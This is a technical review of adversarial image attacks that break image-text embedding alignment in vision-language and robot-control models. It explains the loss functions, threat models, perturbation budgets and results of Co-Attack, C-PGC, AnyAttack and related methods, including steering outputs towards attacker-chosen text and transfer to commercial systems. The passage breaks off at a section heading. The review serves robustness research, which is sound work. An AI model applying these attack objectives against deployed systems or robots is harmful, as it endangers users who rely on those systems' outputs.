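# Adversarial attacks that disrupt image-text alignment in vision-language models: the losses and their effect on outputs

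## How a vision-language model reads an image with an instruction, and how an image can be made to mislead it

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is a language model that also reads images and answers in text. People use LVLMs to caption photographs and answer questions about charts or screenshots, and robotics researchers have adapted some to control robot arms. Like other neural networks that process images, LVLMs can produce badly wrong outputs after small, calculated changes to the pixels.

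Most attacks that exploit this weakness search for pixels that push the model's answer away from the truth. The attacks covered here instead change the image, without using the answer, so that the vectors the model computes from it no longer match those of the accompanying text or those of the clean image. The mismatch is meant to make the output fail. Researchers call the match between image and text vectors image-text alignment, which is unrelated to aligning AI to human values.

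### From pixels to an answer

A vision-language model might be given a photograph of a table with two bowls and a plate, along with the question "Which bowl is next to the plate?" A vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, first cuts the photograph into small squares called image patches. An image of H×W pixels cut into patches of P×P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224×224 photograph with 14×14 patches becomes a 16×16 grid of 256 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and adds a code for its position. A stack of transformer layers then mixes information between all the vectors, so an attacker who changes the pixels in one corner also alters the vectors of unchanged patches.

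The encoder outputs one vector for each square, called a patch token, and one extra vector, called the class token, which belongs to no square. In the original vision transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), the class token represents the whole image and the classifier takes it as input. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that LVLMs typically use the patch tokens instead, so an attack on the class token affects the answer only indirectly.

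Patch tokens have the wrong size and statistics for a language model, so a projector converts them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a single matrix W for this in LLaVA, the open model whose descendants appear in much of the attack literature. The projector computes H = W·Z, where Z is the encoder's output. Each vector in H is an image patch embedding, with as many entries as a word vector in the language model. A tokenizer splits the question into words and word pieces, and a lookup table supplies an instruction token embedding for each.

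Then the model joins the two sequences. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) has a plain description of this step in Qwen2.5-VL, a more recent open model: the patch vectors go into the context "like the embedding of any other token". The language model writes its answer y one token at a time, each conditioned on the image, the question and the tokens already written:

$$p(y \mid H, T) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, H, T)$$

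where T is the sequence of instruction token embeddings. The language model has no other route to the photograph. If the encoder and projector deliver vectors that would suit a picture of a dog, nothing downstream can go back and check the pixels.

Liu, Li and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, so that the language model could reproduce the captions. They then trained W and the language model together, with the encoder still frozen. Neither stage directly compares an image patch embedding with a word embedding. Training favours any vectors the language model can use, so how close those vectors lie to the vectors of matching words must be measured separately.

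Newer models keep the three-part design but compress the image more. Google's Gemma 3 turns an 896×896 image into 4,096 patch vectors and averages them down to 256 before projection, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Qwen3-VL merges each 2×2 block of visual features into one token and adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). In these models, one "image patch embedding" covers several of the original squares.

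### When the output is a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the bowl next to the plate on the plate", and produces robot actions. Its front half is the same pipeline as an LVLM's. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes the open model that most of the robot attacks target. The model has a 600-million-parameter vision encoder, a two-layer projector and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model.

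An OpenVLA action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Its developers divided the usual range of each number into 256 bins and overwrote the 256 least used tokens in Llama's vocabulary with those bins. The model still outputs tokens, but each one means something like "move a little to the left".

Later VLAs stopped using action tokens. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) replaces them with a small network that outputs continuous values. Its model, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts eight time steps of actions at once and can take several camera views, each with 256 patch embeddings. π0, another common target, generates its actions by flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement over several steps. An attack designed around OpenVLA's action tokens has no such tokens to target in either model,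 but both still have an encoder that turns images into vectors.

A robot also acts in a loop, in which the camera supplies a new image after each action or group of actions and the model chooses again. A single wrong movement may be harmless if the next image lets the model correct it, but a misleading object that stays in view makes that image misleading too.

### Cosine similarity and contrastive training

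Attacks on embeddings need a way to express how well two vectors match, and the usual choice is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

The most common vision encoder, CLIP, is also trained using this measure. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each output a single vector in a shared space. At every training step, the two encoders process a batch of N pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. The batch size was 32,768, so each step included over a billion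 false pairs.

The loss behind this is InfoNCE, a name that comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For image vectors u and text vectors t it reads

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(u_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(u_i,t_j)/\tau)}$$

For each image, the N captions are like the options in a multiple-choice question. CLIP turns the cosine similarities into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right caption. CLIP then computes the same loss with images and captions swapped, and averages the two.

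The temperature τ controls how strongly a small difference in cosine affects the probability given to each caption. Suppose the right caption has a cosine of 0.30 with the image and two wrong ones have 0.20. At τ = 1, the right caption gets a probability of about 36%, barely better than chance. At 0.07, CLIP's starting value, it gets 68%. At 0.01, the lowest temperature that Radford and colleagues allowed during training, it gets more than 99.9%. The loss can therefore be low even when the right caption's cosine is only 0.30, because the loss depends on how that cosine compares with those of the other captions.

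CLIP's contrastive loss acts on a vector for the whole image, which in the vision transformer version comes from the class token. LLaVA passes patch tokens to its language model, and the contrastive loss shaped these only indirectly, through their influence on the whole-image vector. OpenVLA's image features are even less directly matched to text, because it combines features from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, with features from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. "Image-text alignment" can therefore refer to different vectors in these models, so any discussion of it needs to specify which ones.

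The attack losses reuse this machinery, sometimes almost symbol for symbol, with the attacker trying to drive the loss up.

### How to make an image misleading

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model go wrong. In the classic version, the change is too faint to notice. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image v and keeps it within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Because pixel values run from 0 to 255, researchers write the budget as a fraction of 255. Mei and colleagues mostly use 2/255 and 4/255. At 4/255, each colour value can change by at most 1.6% of its range.

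To find δ, most researchers use projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made the standard attack. Despite its name, the method usually increases the attacker's loss. It computes how the loss would change with each pixel, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. It repeats these steps many times.

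Faint perturbations have a practical drawback: the attacker must edit the image after the camera has taken it. An adversarial patch avoids this. It is a visible square, printed or pasted, in which the pixels may take any value. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, put such a sticker on a table and got an image classifier to report a toaster with 99% confidence. With a mask p that equals 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

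$$v' = (1-p)\odot v + p\odot\delta$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. For robots, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a square of 50×50 pixels in a 224×224 image. It covers 5% of the picture and, depending on where it lands, overlaps between 16 and 25 of the 256 image patches.

A perturbation can be made for one image or for many. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding a single faint pattern to natural photographs makes a classifier mislabel most of them. Adversarial patches for robots also have to work across many images, because the scene changes whenever the arm moves.

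An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted one needs a particular output, such as the toaster. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to embeddings. It classes an attack as untargeted misalignment if it drives an embedding away from its clean counterparts, and as targeted misalignment if it makes the embedding resemble some chosen content.

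The last part of a threat model is the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients through all of it. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals, but can send it queries or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it still works on the victim model. Grey-box access falls between the two, and authors use the term loosely. Li and colleagues give examples such as knowing the training data, or the architecture without its parameters. Mei and colleagues use it to mean having only the vision encoder, the sense that matters most for attacks on embeddings.

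### Attacking the answer or attacking the vectors

A conventional white-box attack on an LVLM maximises the error of the answer:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; -\log p(y \mid v+\delta,\, t)$$

To do this, the attacker needs the correct answer y, the question t, and gradients through the entire language model. The resulting perturbation is specific to the task it was made for. Mei and colleagues found that perturbations made to ruin captions did comparatively little harm to question answering, and vice versa.

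An attack on embeddings replaces this objective with one that uses only internal vectors, such as the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked patch tokens. It needs no correct answer, and if it uses only visual features, it needs no question either, so one perturbed image works for every question. Backpropagation starts at the encoder or the projector, so in OpenVLA the gradients pass through roughly 600 million parameters instead of more than 7 billion.

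Mei and colleagues timed attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B over the whole COCO captioning set, estimating the white-box times from smaller samples. Their encoder-only attack took 8.5 hours, while a standard white-box attack would have taken 25.5 and a stronger white-box ensemble 41.9. That makes their attack about five times faster than the ensemble. They report an eightfold speedup, but that figure comes from a shorter, 5.3-hour run with twice the perturbation budget. Grey-box attacks aren't always faster than white-box ones. VT-Attack, an earlier grey-box method, took 65 hours because it ran for many more iterations.

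The access a grey-box attacker needs depends on how the victim model was trained. LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen in training, so anyone who downloads the public CLIP encoder has the victim's own encoder. OpenVLA's developers found that they had to train the vision encoder along with the rest of the model to get good robot control. Its weights therefore differ from those of the public encoders it started from, and a grey-box attacker needs OpenVLA's version. The robot attack by Xu and colleagues needs less access than earlier attacks on OpenVLA, which required every parameter, but a good deal more than a copy of CLIP. They describe it as requiring only "encoder parameters", but their encoder includes the projector, and they also use the instruction's token embeddings because they compare image patches with words in the language model's input space.

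The attacker gives up direct control over the output. Mei and colleagues offer a partial guarantee for a linear projector W. If the attack moves the encoder's output by at least Δ, the projector's output moves by at least σΔ, where σ is the smallest singular value of W. They assume σ is above zero, so the change can't vanish inside the projector. However, the LLaVA-1.5 models in their experiments have a two-layer, nonlinear projector, which this proof doesn't cover. In a model like Gemma 3, which averages neighbouring vectors, opposite changes could cancel out. More importantly, the bound guarantees only that the language model receives different vectors, not that it gives a different answer.

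### Measuring the damage

The usual score for captions is CIDEr. It counts the sequences of one to four words that the model's caption shares with several human-written captions of the same image, giving more weight to sequences that are rare across the dataset. CIDEr isn't a percentage, and good models score above 100. Mei and colleagues measured 115.5 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on clean COCO images. A score near zero means that the caption shares almost no wording with the human ones, but the caption could be either gibberish or a fluent description of some other scene.

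Visual question answering (VQA) accuracy is measured by comparing a model's answer with ten human answers to the same question. The model gets full credit if at least three people gave that answer, and partial credit if only one or two did. Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model can score some points without using the image. If an attack lowers accuracy to 38%, for example, the model may be using less of the image than that score suggests.

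Some papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The rate means little unless the reader knows the aim, because papers use the same term for changing the caption in any way and for the harder task of making it describe a scene the attacker chose.

For robots the measure is the failure rate, the share of task attempts that the robot doesn't complete, and the usual testing ground is LIBERO, a simulation of a robot arm at a table. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study robots that learn one task after another, and VLA researchers have since adopted it as a general exam. They use four suites of ten tasks each:

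| Suite | What the ten tasks involve |
|---|---|
| Spatial | Put a bowl on a plate; a second, identical bowl differs only in its position |
| Object | Pick up and place a different object in each task |
| Goal | The same objects in the same places; only the goal changes |
| Long | Longer tasks with varied objects, layouts and goals |

The Goal suite is especially relevant to image-text alignment because its scenes are the same from task to task, and only the instruction specifies what the robot should do. In the other suites, a model could in principle guess much of the task from how the table looks. Kim and colleagues saw a similar problem on a real two-armed robot, where policies could rely on visual cues and neglect the instruction.

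The simulator checks for success using conditions such as "the bowl is on the plate", with no partial credit. A robot that carefully delivers the wrong bowl fails just as one that flails in the air does, though only the first seems to have misunderstood its instruction.

A model's failure rate under attack also needs to be compared with its failure rate without one. Xu and colleagues gave each task 50 attempts and averaged the results over three random seeds. With no attack, OpenVLA failed 25.3% of the time across the four suites and 48.1% of the time on the Long suite. OpenVLA-OFT failed 2.8% of the time. Xu and colleagues measured a failure rate of just under 15% for π0, while Kim and colleagues had reported 5.8% for the same model family, so the failure rate without an attack also depends on who fine-tuned and ran the model.

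Current models score near the maximum on the standard suites, but their scores can fall sharply even without an attacker. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same but changed the robot's hardware and setup, such as the camera mounting or table height. The pooled success rate of nine recent VLAs fell from 93.2% to 50.9% at the highest severity. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), distracting instructions nearly eliminated success for two of the seven models tested. An adversarial patch may raise the failure rate partly because it is an unfamiliar object in the image, so Xu and colleagues also tested squares of random noise of the same size.

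## Attacks that separate an image from its caption in a shared embedding space

The simplest use of CLIP's whole-image and whole-caption vectors is image-text retrieval, which ranks captions by their cosine similarity to a photograph, or photographs by their similarity to a caption. The ranking is the output, so an attacker who lowers the similarity between a photograph and its own caption changes the output directly. An LVLM must still turn its image vectors into a written answer, so a successful attack on retrieval is only weak evidence that the attack would change an LVLM's answers.

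Researchers first built alignment attacks for retrieval models and later tried the idea on models that generate text. Xu and colleagues cite five of the resulting papers to support the claim that attacks on embeddings are "generally highly effective against LVLMs", and infer that robot models probably share the weakness. The five papers tested different things, and some hardly tested LVLMs.

### Co-Attack and Set-level Guidance Attack

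*Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) introduced Co-Attack, which changes an image and its caption together. Co-Attack and its successor are now mostly of historical interest. They were tested mainly on CLIP, ALBEF and TCL, models from 2021 and 2022, in the task of matching images with text. ALBEF and TCL, unlike CLIP, also have an encoder that fuses the image and the text into a joint representation.

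Changing both inputs can work less well than changing one. In one example, a perturbed image made ALBEF judge that a picture contradicted a sentence it actually supported. When the attacker also altered the sentence, without coordinating the two changes, the attack failed. Co-Attack avoids this by swapping one word in the caption first and then fitting the image perturbation to the altered caption t′. Against CLIP it maximises

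$$D\big(E_I(v'),E_I(v)\big)+\alpha\,D\big(E_I(v'),E_T(t')\big)$$

where E_I and E_T are the image and text encoders, v and v′ are the clean and attacked images, and D is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of difference. The first term pushes the attacked image away from the clean one and uses no text. The second pushes it away from the altered caption, with a weight of α. Against ALBEF and TCL, Co-Attack pushes the fused representation away from its clean counterpart instead.

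The attacker had white-box access and a perturbation budget of 2/255. On Flickr30K, swapping a word alone defeated CLIP's caption retrieval 20% of the time, and perturbing the image alone did so 56% of the time. Making both changes without coordinating them succeeded 64% of the time, while Co-Attack, which coordinates them, succeeded 74% of the time.

In the same experiments, success depended on whether the attack targeted the vectors the task uses. Visual entailment, which means judging whether a picture supports a sentence, relies on ALBEF's fused representation. Attacks on this task succeeded 53% of the time when they targeted the fused representation and 40% when they targeted the separate image and text vectors. Zhang, Yi and Sang also report 79% for Co-Attack on entailment, but they attacked the model's output scores in that comparison, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of attacking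 embeddings.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, found that Co-Attack transferred poorly between models. Examples made on ALBEF succeeded against ALBEF 77% of the time, but only 15% against TCL, which has the same architecture. This was partly because each photograph in these datasets has about five captions, and Co-Attack pushes the image away from just one. On a second model, the image could end up near one of the others. Lu and colleagues found this in 41% to 51% of the cases where Co-Attack had fooled ALBEF, depending on the second model.

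Their own attack pushes the image away from all its captions, at several image sizes:

$$\max_{v'}\;-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{s\in S}\cos\big(E_I(g(v',s)),\,E_T(t'_i)\big)$$

Here g resizes the image to scale s, and t′₁ to t′_M are the captions, each with one word swapped. With the same budget of 2/255, success rose to 97% on ALBEF and 45% on TCL. Against CLIP it was only 33%, and the image may have contributed little of that, since swapping a word alone succeeded 29% of the time and an ordinary image perturbation alone 9%. An attacker who can only alter what a camera sees can't change the caption.

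Lu and colleagues ran one test on generated text. They used ALBEF to make adversarial images and had BLIP, a small captioning model with no large language model, caption them. BLIP's CIDEr score fell from 133.3 to 116.0, which is about what LLaVA-1.5-7B scores on clean COCO images. Even when the attack was both made and tested on ALBEF, the model's accuracy at locating a described object fell only from 58% to 54%.

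### C-PGC: a contrastive loss with its pairs reversed

Both of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. In *One Perturbation is Enough*, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) looked for a single image perturbation and a single replacement word that would work on nearly every input. They first adapted older universal attacks by maximising the distance between the attacked image and its captions, but the success rates were low. They attributed this to the older methods' focus on the image, which neglects the text and how the two interact. Because contrastive training had created the alignment, they tried to destroy it with the same kind of loss, but with the positive and negative pairs swapped.

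Their method, C-PGC, trains a generator network to turn fixed random noise into a perturbation δ, with a budget of 12/255. During training, the generator also receives the vectors of the current image's captions. The contrastive part of its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL}=\log\frac{A}{A+B},\qquad A=\sum_{i,j}s(v_i+\delta,\,t_j),\qquad B=\sum_{i,k}s(v_i+\delta,\,t'_k)$$

with

$$s(v,t)=\exp\big(\cos(E_I(v),E_T(t))/\tau\big)$$

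The v_i are resized and slightly noisy copies of one image, the t_j are its true captions, and the t′_k are captions of a different image. A is the summed similarity to the true captions, B is the sum for the wrong ones, and the fraction is the true captions' share of the total. Ordinary InfoNCE has a minus sign in front of the logarithm, so training raises that share. C-PGC minimises the loss without the minus sign, so training lowers the share. In contrastive learning terms, the true captions become the negative examples and the wrong captions become the positive ones.

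The loss equals −log(1 + B/A), so the generator can reduce it by pushing A down or by pulling B up. Pushing A down may not be enough to make retrieval fail. For example, with one true caption at a cosine of 0.30, one wrong caption at 0.05, and a temperature of 0.1, the true caption has 92% of the total. If the attack pushes the true caption's cosine down to 0.10, it still has 62% and ranks first. If the attack also pulls the wrong caption up to 0.25, the true caption's share falls to 18% and the wrong caption ranks first.

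Fang and colleagues reason similarly that pushing corresponds to the goal of a traditional untargeted attack, while pulling moves the image out of its original region and into a particular wrong one. They pull it toward whichever caption set in a random batch is farthest from the clean image.

C-PGC adds a feature-deviation loss, which measures how far the attacked image's features lie from the clean ones and ignores text:

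$$\mathcal{L}_{Dis}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big\|E_I(v_i^{adv})-E_I(v_j)\big\|_2$$

where the v_i^adv are resized and noisy copies of the attacked image. To find out what each part contributes, Fang and colleagues trained versions on ALBEF with different losses, including plain cosine and squared distance between an image and its captions. These are the success rates in percent for caption retrieval on Flickr30K:

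| Loss | ALBEF (white-box) | TCL | CLIP (transformer) | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to captions | 12.0 | 14.4 | 37.3 | 19.7 |
| Cosine to captions | 57.6 | 37.1 | 37.5 | 23.3 |
| Contrastive | 79.5 | 56.5 | 39.8 | 42.4 |
| Feature deviation | 76.5 | 35.0 | 43.0 | 27.1 |
| Squared distance + feature deviation | 81.1 | 48.8 | 41.5 | 36.0 |
| Cosine + feature deviation | 65.2 | 36.1 | 42.2 | 36.9 |
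| Contrastive + feature deviation | 90.1 | 62.1 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

Fang and colleagues give two conflicting sets of figures for the contrastive loss alone. The table uses the set that agrees with their discussion.

The contrastive loss clearly beats plain cosine and squared distance, and its advantage is largest on models similar to ALBEF. But the feature-deviation loss, which doesn't use captions, also beats both on ALBEF, and adding cosine to it lowers success there from 76.5% to 65.2%. So simply pushing an image away from its captions isn't obviously better than damaging its features. The contrastive loss mainly improves transfer. Combined with feature deviation, it raises success on TCL from 35.0% to 62.1%.

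That gain depends on how the wrong captions are chosen. When Fang and colleagues picked them at random, success on ALBEF dropped to 61.9%, worse than with no contrastive loss. The choice of loss hardly matters against CLIP, where every version had a success rate between 37% and 43%. These attacks also swap a word, which may account for much of their success, as it apparently did for Lu and colleagues.

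Fang and colleagues also found that their attack, C-PGC, increased the average distance between image and caption vectors in ALBEF by 8.8%. Another universal attack, ETU, increased it by 8.7%, but C-PGC fooled caption retrieval 90% of the time and ETU 78%. Average distance is evidently a poor predictor of how often an attack succeeds, perhaps because retrieval depends on which caption ranks first.

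C-PGC degraded generated text much more than Set-level Guidance Attack did, though with six times the perturbation budget. BLIP's CIDEr score fell from 133.3 to 92.5 when the perturbation came from ALBEF, and to 62.5 when it came from BLIP itself. C-PGC isn't among the five papers that Xu and colleagues cite, although its captioning result would have supported their claim better than Co-Attack's retrieval results.

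### Matching a target text or a target image

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) attacked actual LVLMs, with the harder goal of making the model describe a scene the attacker had chosen. They assumed black-box access, so they made their adversarial images using public surrogates such as CLIP and BLIP, hoping the attack would transfer to the target models. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

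The obvious approach is to move the image vector towards the vector of the target text c. The alternative is to have an image generator h draw the target text and move the image vector towards that of the drawing:

$$\text{text matching:}\quad \max_{v'}\;E_I(v')^{\top}E_T(c)$$

$$\text{image matching:}\quad \max_{v'}\;E_I(v')^{\top}E_I(h(c))$$

Zhao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion for h, ImageNet photographs as the starting images and random COCO captions as targets. They asked each victim model what the image contained and used CLIP text encoders to compare its response with the target. The table gives the average similarity over five encoders. The column for unattacked images gives the baseline similarity, when the response is unrelated to the target.

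| Victim | Unattacked image | Text matching | Image matching | Image matching, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Image matching transferred better than text matching to every victim model, though neither method had much effect on LLaVA or Img2Prompt. The text-matching results for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical under all five encoders, which looks like a copying error, so the comparison for at least one of these two models is unreliable.

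The order was reversed on the surrogate models. With one version of CLIP, similarity to the target text was 0.14 for an unrelated photograph, 0.31 for a generated picture of the target, 0.30 after image matching and 0.57 after text matching. Zhao and colleagues suggest that optimising directly for image-text similarity overfits to the surrogate. The scores are consistent with that explanation, since text matching scored far above a picture that really showed the target. Image matching scored about the same as such a picture, which another model is more likely to recognise. However, they didn't test the explanation separately. They had distrusted text matching from the start because earlier research suggested that vision-language models treat a sentence as little more than a bag of words.

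The strongest results, in the last column, came from adding a stage in which the attacker repeatedly queries the victim model and adjusts the image until the written response resembles the target. This works even on LLaVA, but it uses the model's answers, so it is no longer an attack on embeddings alone.

### Adversarial Illusions

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, attacked encoders that put images, text and sound into a single space. The attacker picks any target y, such as a sentence, and minimises

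$$1-\cos\big(E(v+\delta),\,E(y)\big)$$

In ImageBind, one of these encoders, images and their correct labels had an average cosine similarity of 0.29. A perturbation of at most 1/255 raised the similarity between an image and a random wrong label to 0.57, and ImageBind classified 93% of the perturbed images as that label. With a limit of 16/255, the similarity rose to 0.96 and every attack succeeded. As with text matching on CLIP, the false matches were much closer than genuine ones.

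Zhang, Jha and colleagues call this setting white-box because the attacker has the whole encoder. The attacker doesn't have the models that use the encoder's output, so this report classes the access as grey-box when the victim is a text generator.

The only text generator Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested was PandaGPT, a language model that takes ImageBind embeddings as input. They moved the embeddings of thermal-camera images towards that of the sentence "A criminal with a gun" and prompted PandaGPT to describe each image. They then used GPT-4o to classify whether each response described anything unsafe. It flagged none of the responses to the original images and roughly two-thirds of those to the attacked ones (the paper gives both 64% and 68%). The attack did change the generated text, but "anything unsafe" is a looser test than a description of an armed criminal. PandaGPT is also unusually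 exposed to this attack because its input is the embedding that the attack controls, whereas LLaVA takes a separate vector for each image patch.

Another of their experiments shows that an attack can fool classification without fooling image generation. They attacked ImageBind using only queries and stopped early, when the average cosine with the target was 0.26. The attack fooled classification 98% of the time, but none of the pictures an image generator produced from the same embeddings were classified as the target. With more queries, the cosine rose to 0.37, and 38% of the generated pictures matched the target.

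Transfer between models depended almost entirely on whether their image encoders shared an origin. Images made on a transformer version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, fooled ImageBind every time, because ImageBind's image encoder started out as a CLIP transformer. Between transformer and convolutional versions of OpenCLIP, the success rate was 0% or 1%. Making the images on one model of each type together raised it to at least 90%.

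Fine-tuning an encoder could also stop attacks from transferring to it. AudioCLIP's developers continued training a CLIP encoder on audiovisual data. Attacks made on related encoders failed against the finished model and worked only against a partly trained version that was still close to CLIP. This may matter for robots, since OpenVLA's developers also fine-tuned its vision encoder.

Three percent of the attacks transferred directly to Titan, Amazon's commercial embedding model. Adding queries, about 18,000 per image on average, raised this to 42%.

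### AnyAttack

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, trained a generator that can aim for any target image without a fresh optimisation. A frozen CLIP encoder turns the target image x_i into a vector z_i, and the generator turns z_i into faint noise. The noise is then added to an unrelated photograph, and the encoder computes the attacked vector z_i^adv. For a batch of n targets, the pre-training loss is

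$$\mathcal{L}_{Pre}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i^{adv}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j^{adv}/\tau)}$$

AnyAttack uses InfoNCE in its normal direction. Training raises the similarity between each target image and its own attacked photograph, relative to the other attacked photographs in the batch. The loss contains no text, so the attack affects image-text matching only because CLIP puts similar images near similar captions. In this respect it resembles Zhao and colleagues' image matching. Li and colleagues' survey lists AnyAttack among attacks on a single input type, separately from those that misalign images and text.

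Zhang, Ye and colleagues pre-trained the generator on LAION-400M, a collection of web images, then fine-tuned it for particular tasks, in some versions with extra surrogate models. They tested the attack on three other versions of CLIP, measuring how often a search with the attacked photograph returned the target's captions and vice versa, averaged over the top 1, 5 and 10 results. The best version of AnyAttack scored 33% to 36%, while versions without the extra surrogates scored 15% to 26%.

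They also retested both of Zhao and colleagues' methods with the CLIP surrogate used for AnyAttack. Text matching and image matching each scored about 1%, close to chance.

The retest included captions from InstructBLIP, an LVLM from 2023. Zhang, Ye and colleagues compared these captions with the target's using CIDEr, so a high score means a successful attack. Image matching scored 3.4, text matching 3.3, and AnyAttack without extra surrogates 7.0. An attack adapted from one on image classifiers scored 11.8. A caption that properly described the target should score many times higher. Image matching also lost its advantage over text matching, but both scores are too low for the comparison to mean much. The attacks may still have made InstructBLIP describe the original photograph badly, which these scores don't measure.

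Zhang, Ye and colleagues also report that AnyAttack transferred to commercial systems: Google Gemini, Claude Sonnet, Microsoft Copilot and OpenAI's GPT.

### Do the five papers show that LVLMs are vulnerable?

The table lists what each of the five papers found on models that generate text, leaving out the attacks that used queries.

| Attack | Text generators tested | Access to the victim's encoder | Goal | Result |
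|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack | None | – | – | – |
| Set-level Guidance Attack | BLIP | None | Any worse caption | CIDEr from 133.3 to 116.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | BLIP, UniDiffuser, Img2Prompt, BLIP-2, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 | None | A chosen text | With image matching, similarity to the target up by 0.01 (LLaVA) to 0.31 (BLIP) |
| Adversarial Illusions | PandaGPT | Full | A chosen text | About two-thirds of responses judged unsafe |
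| AnyAttack | Several LVLMs and commercial systems | None | A chosen image | On InstructBLIP, CIDEr against the target of 7.0 without extra surrogates |

The evidence that these attacks work against LVLMs is mixed. Co-Attack's results apply to LVLMs only by analogy, and Set-level Guidance Attack made one small captioning model slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues steered several generative models, but their transferred images hardly affected LLaVA, the model they tested that is most similar to those in later attack research. Adversarial Illusions worked well on a language model that reads the attacked embedding directly. AnyAttack has the broadest claim to success on LVLMs, though its InstructBLIP result shows that strong retrieval scores don't always carry over to captions.

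The papers show that attackers with access to an encoder can move its embeddings almost anywhere with faint perturbations, that this ruins retrieval and classification, and that it can also affect generated text. But none of the five tested an untargeted attack on an LVLM, and Xu and colleagues' attack on robots is untargeted. Causing any wrong output should be easier than causing a chosen one, so the weak targeted results are not strong evidence against their approach. Attacks on an LVLM's own vision encoder are much closer to what Xu and colleagues did, and later researchers tested how these attacks affect captions and answers.

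The evidence is also old, because the open LVLMs in these tests date from 2023 and developers have since replaced the commercial systems several times. Zhao and colleagues' transfer attacks had almost no effect when Zhang, Ye and colleagues retested them on a different set of victim models, so the early results may not carry over to newer ones.

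## Whether image patches and words are aligned inside the model

The attacks on retrieval targeted the cosine similarity between one image vector and one caption vector. An LVLM has hundreds of image patch embeddings and a handful of instruction token embeddings, and LLaVA's training never compares the two directly, so there may be little alignment at the input for an attacker to destroy. Whether patches and words are aligned depends partly on what "alignment" means, because researchers use the word for three different relationships.

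### Three relationships with one name

Suppose a robot running OpenVLA faces a table and receives the instruction "pick up the black bowl".

*Whole-image alignment* is the match that CLIP learns, here between the whole photograph and a caption such as "a black bowl on a table".

*Input alignment* concerns the vectors that enter the language model. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) reports that these vectors have 4,096 entries each in OpenVLA. If a bowl covers a dozen image patches, input alignment would mean that the embeddings of those patches are closer to the embedding of "bowl" than the embeddings of the other patches are.

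*Grounding* is a link that forms while the language model runs. In some layer, the position holding "bowl", or the position that produces the action, receives information from the image patches showing the bowl. The robot needs this link to reach for the right object.

A model can have grounding without input alignment, because attention doesn't compare vectors as they stand. An attention head multiplies the word's vector x by one learned matrix and the patch's vector z by another, and compares the results:

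$$\text{score}=\frac{(W_Q\,x)\cdot(W_K\,z)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where d is the number of entries in each result. Imagine vectors with only two entries, with "bowl" at (1, 0) and a patch of the bowl at (0, 1). Their cosine is 0. But if W_Q leaves the word in place and W_K gives the patch a quarter-turn onto (1, 0), the head treats them as a perfect match. Anyone who checked only the cosine at the input would conclude that the model can't connect the word to the object.

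### The gap inside CLIP

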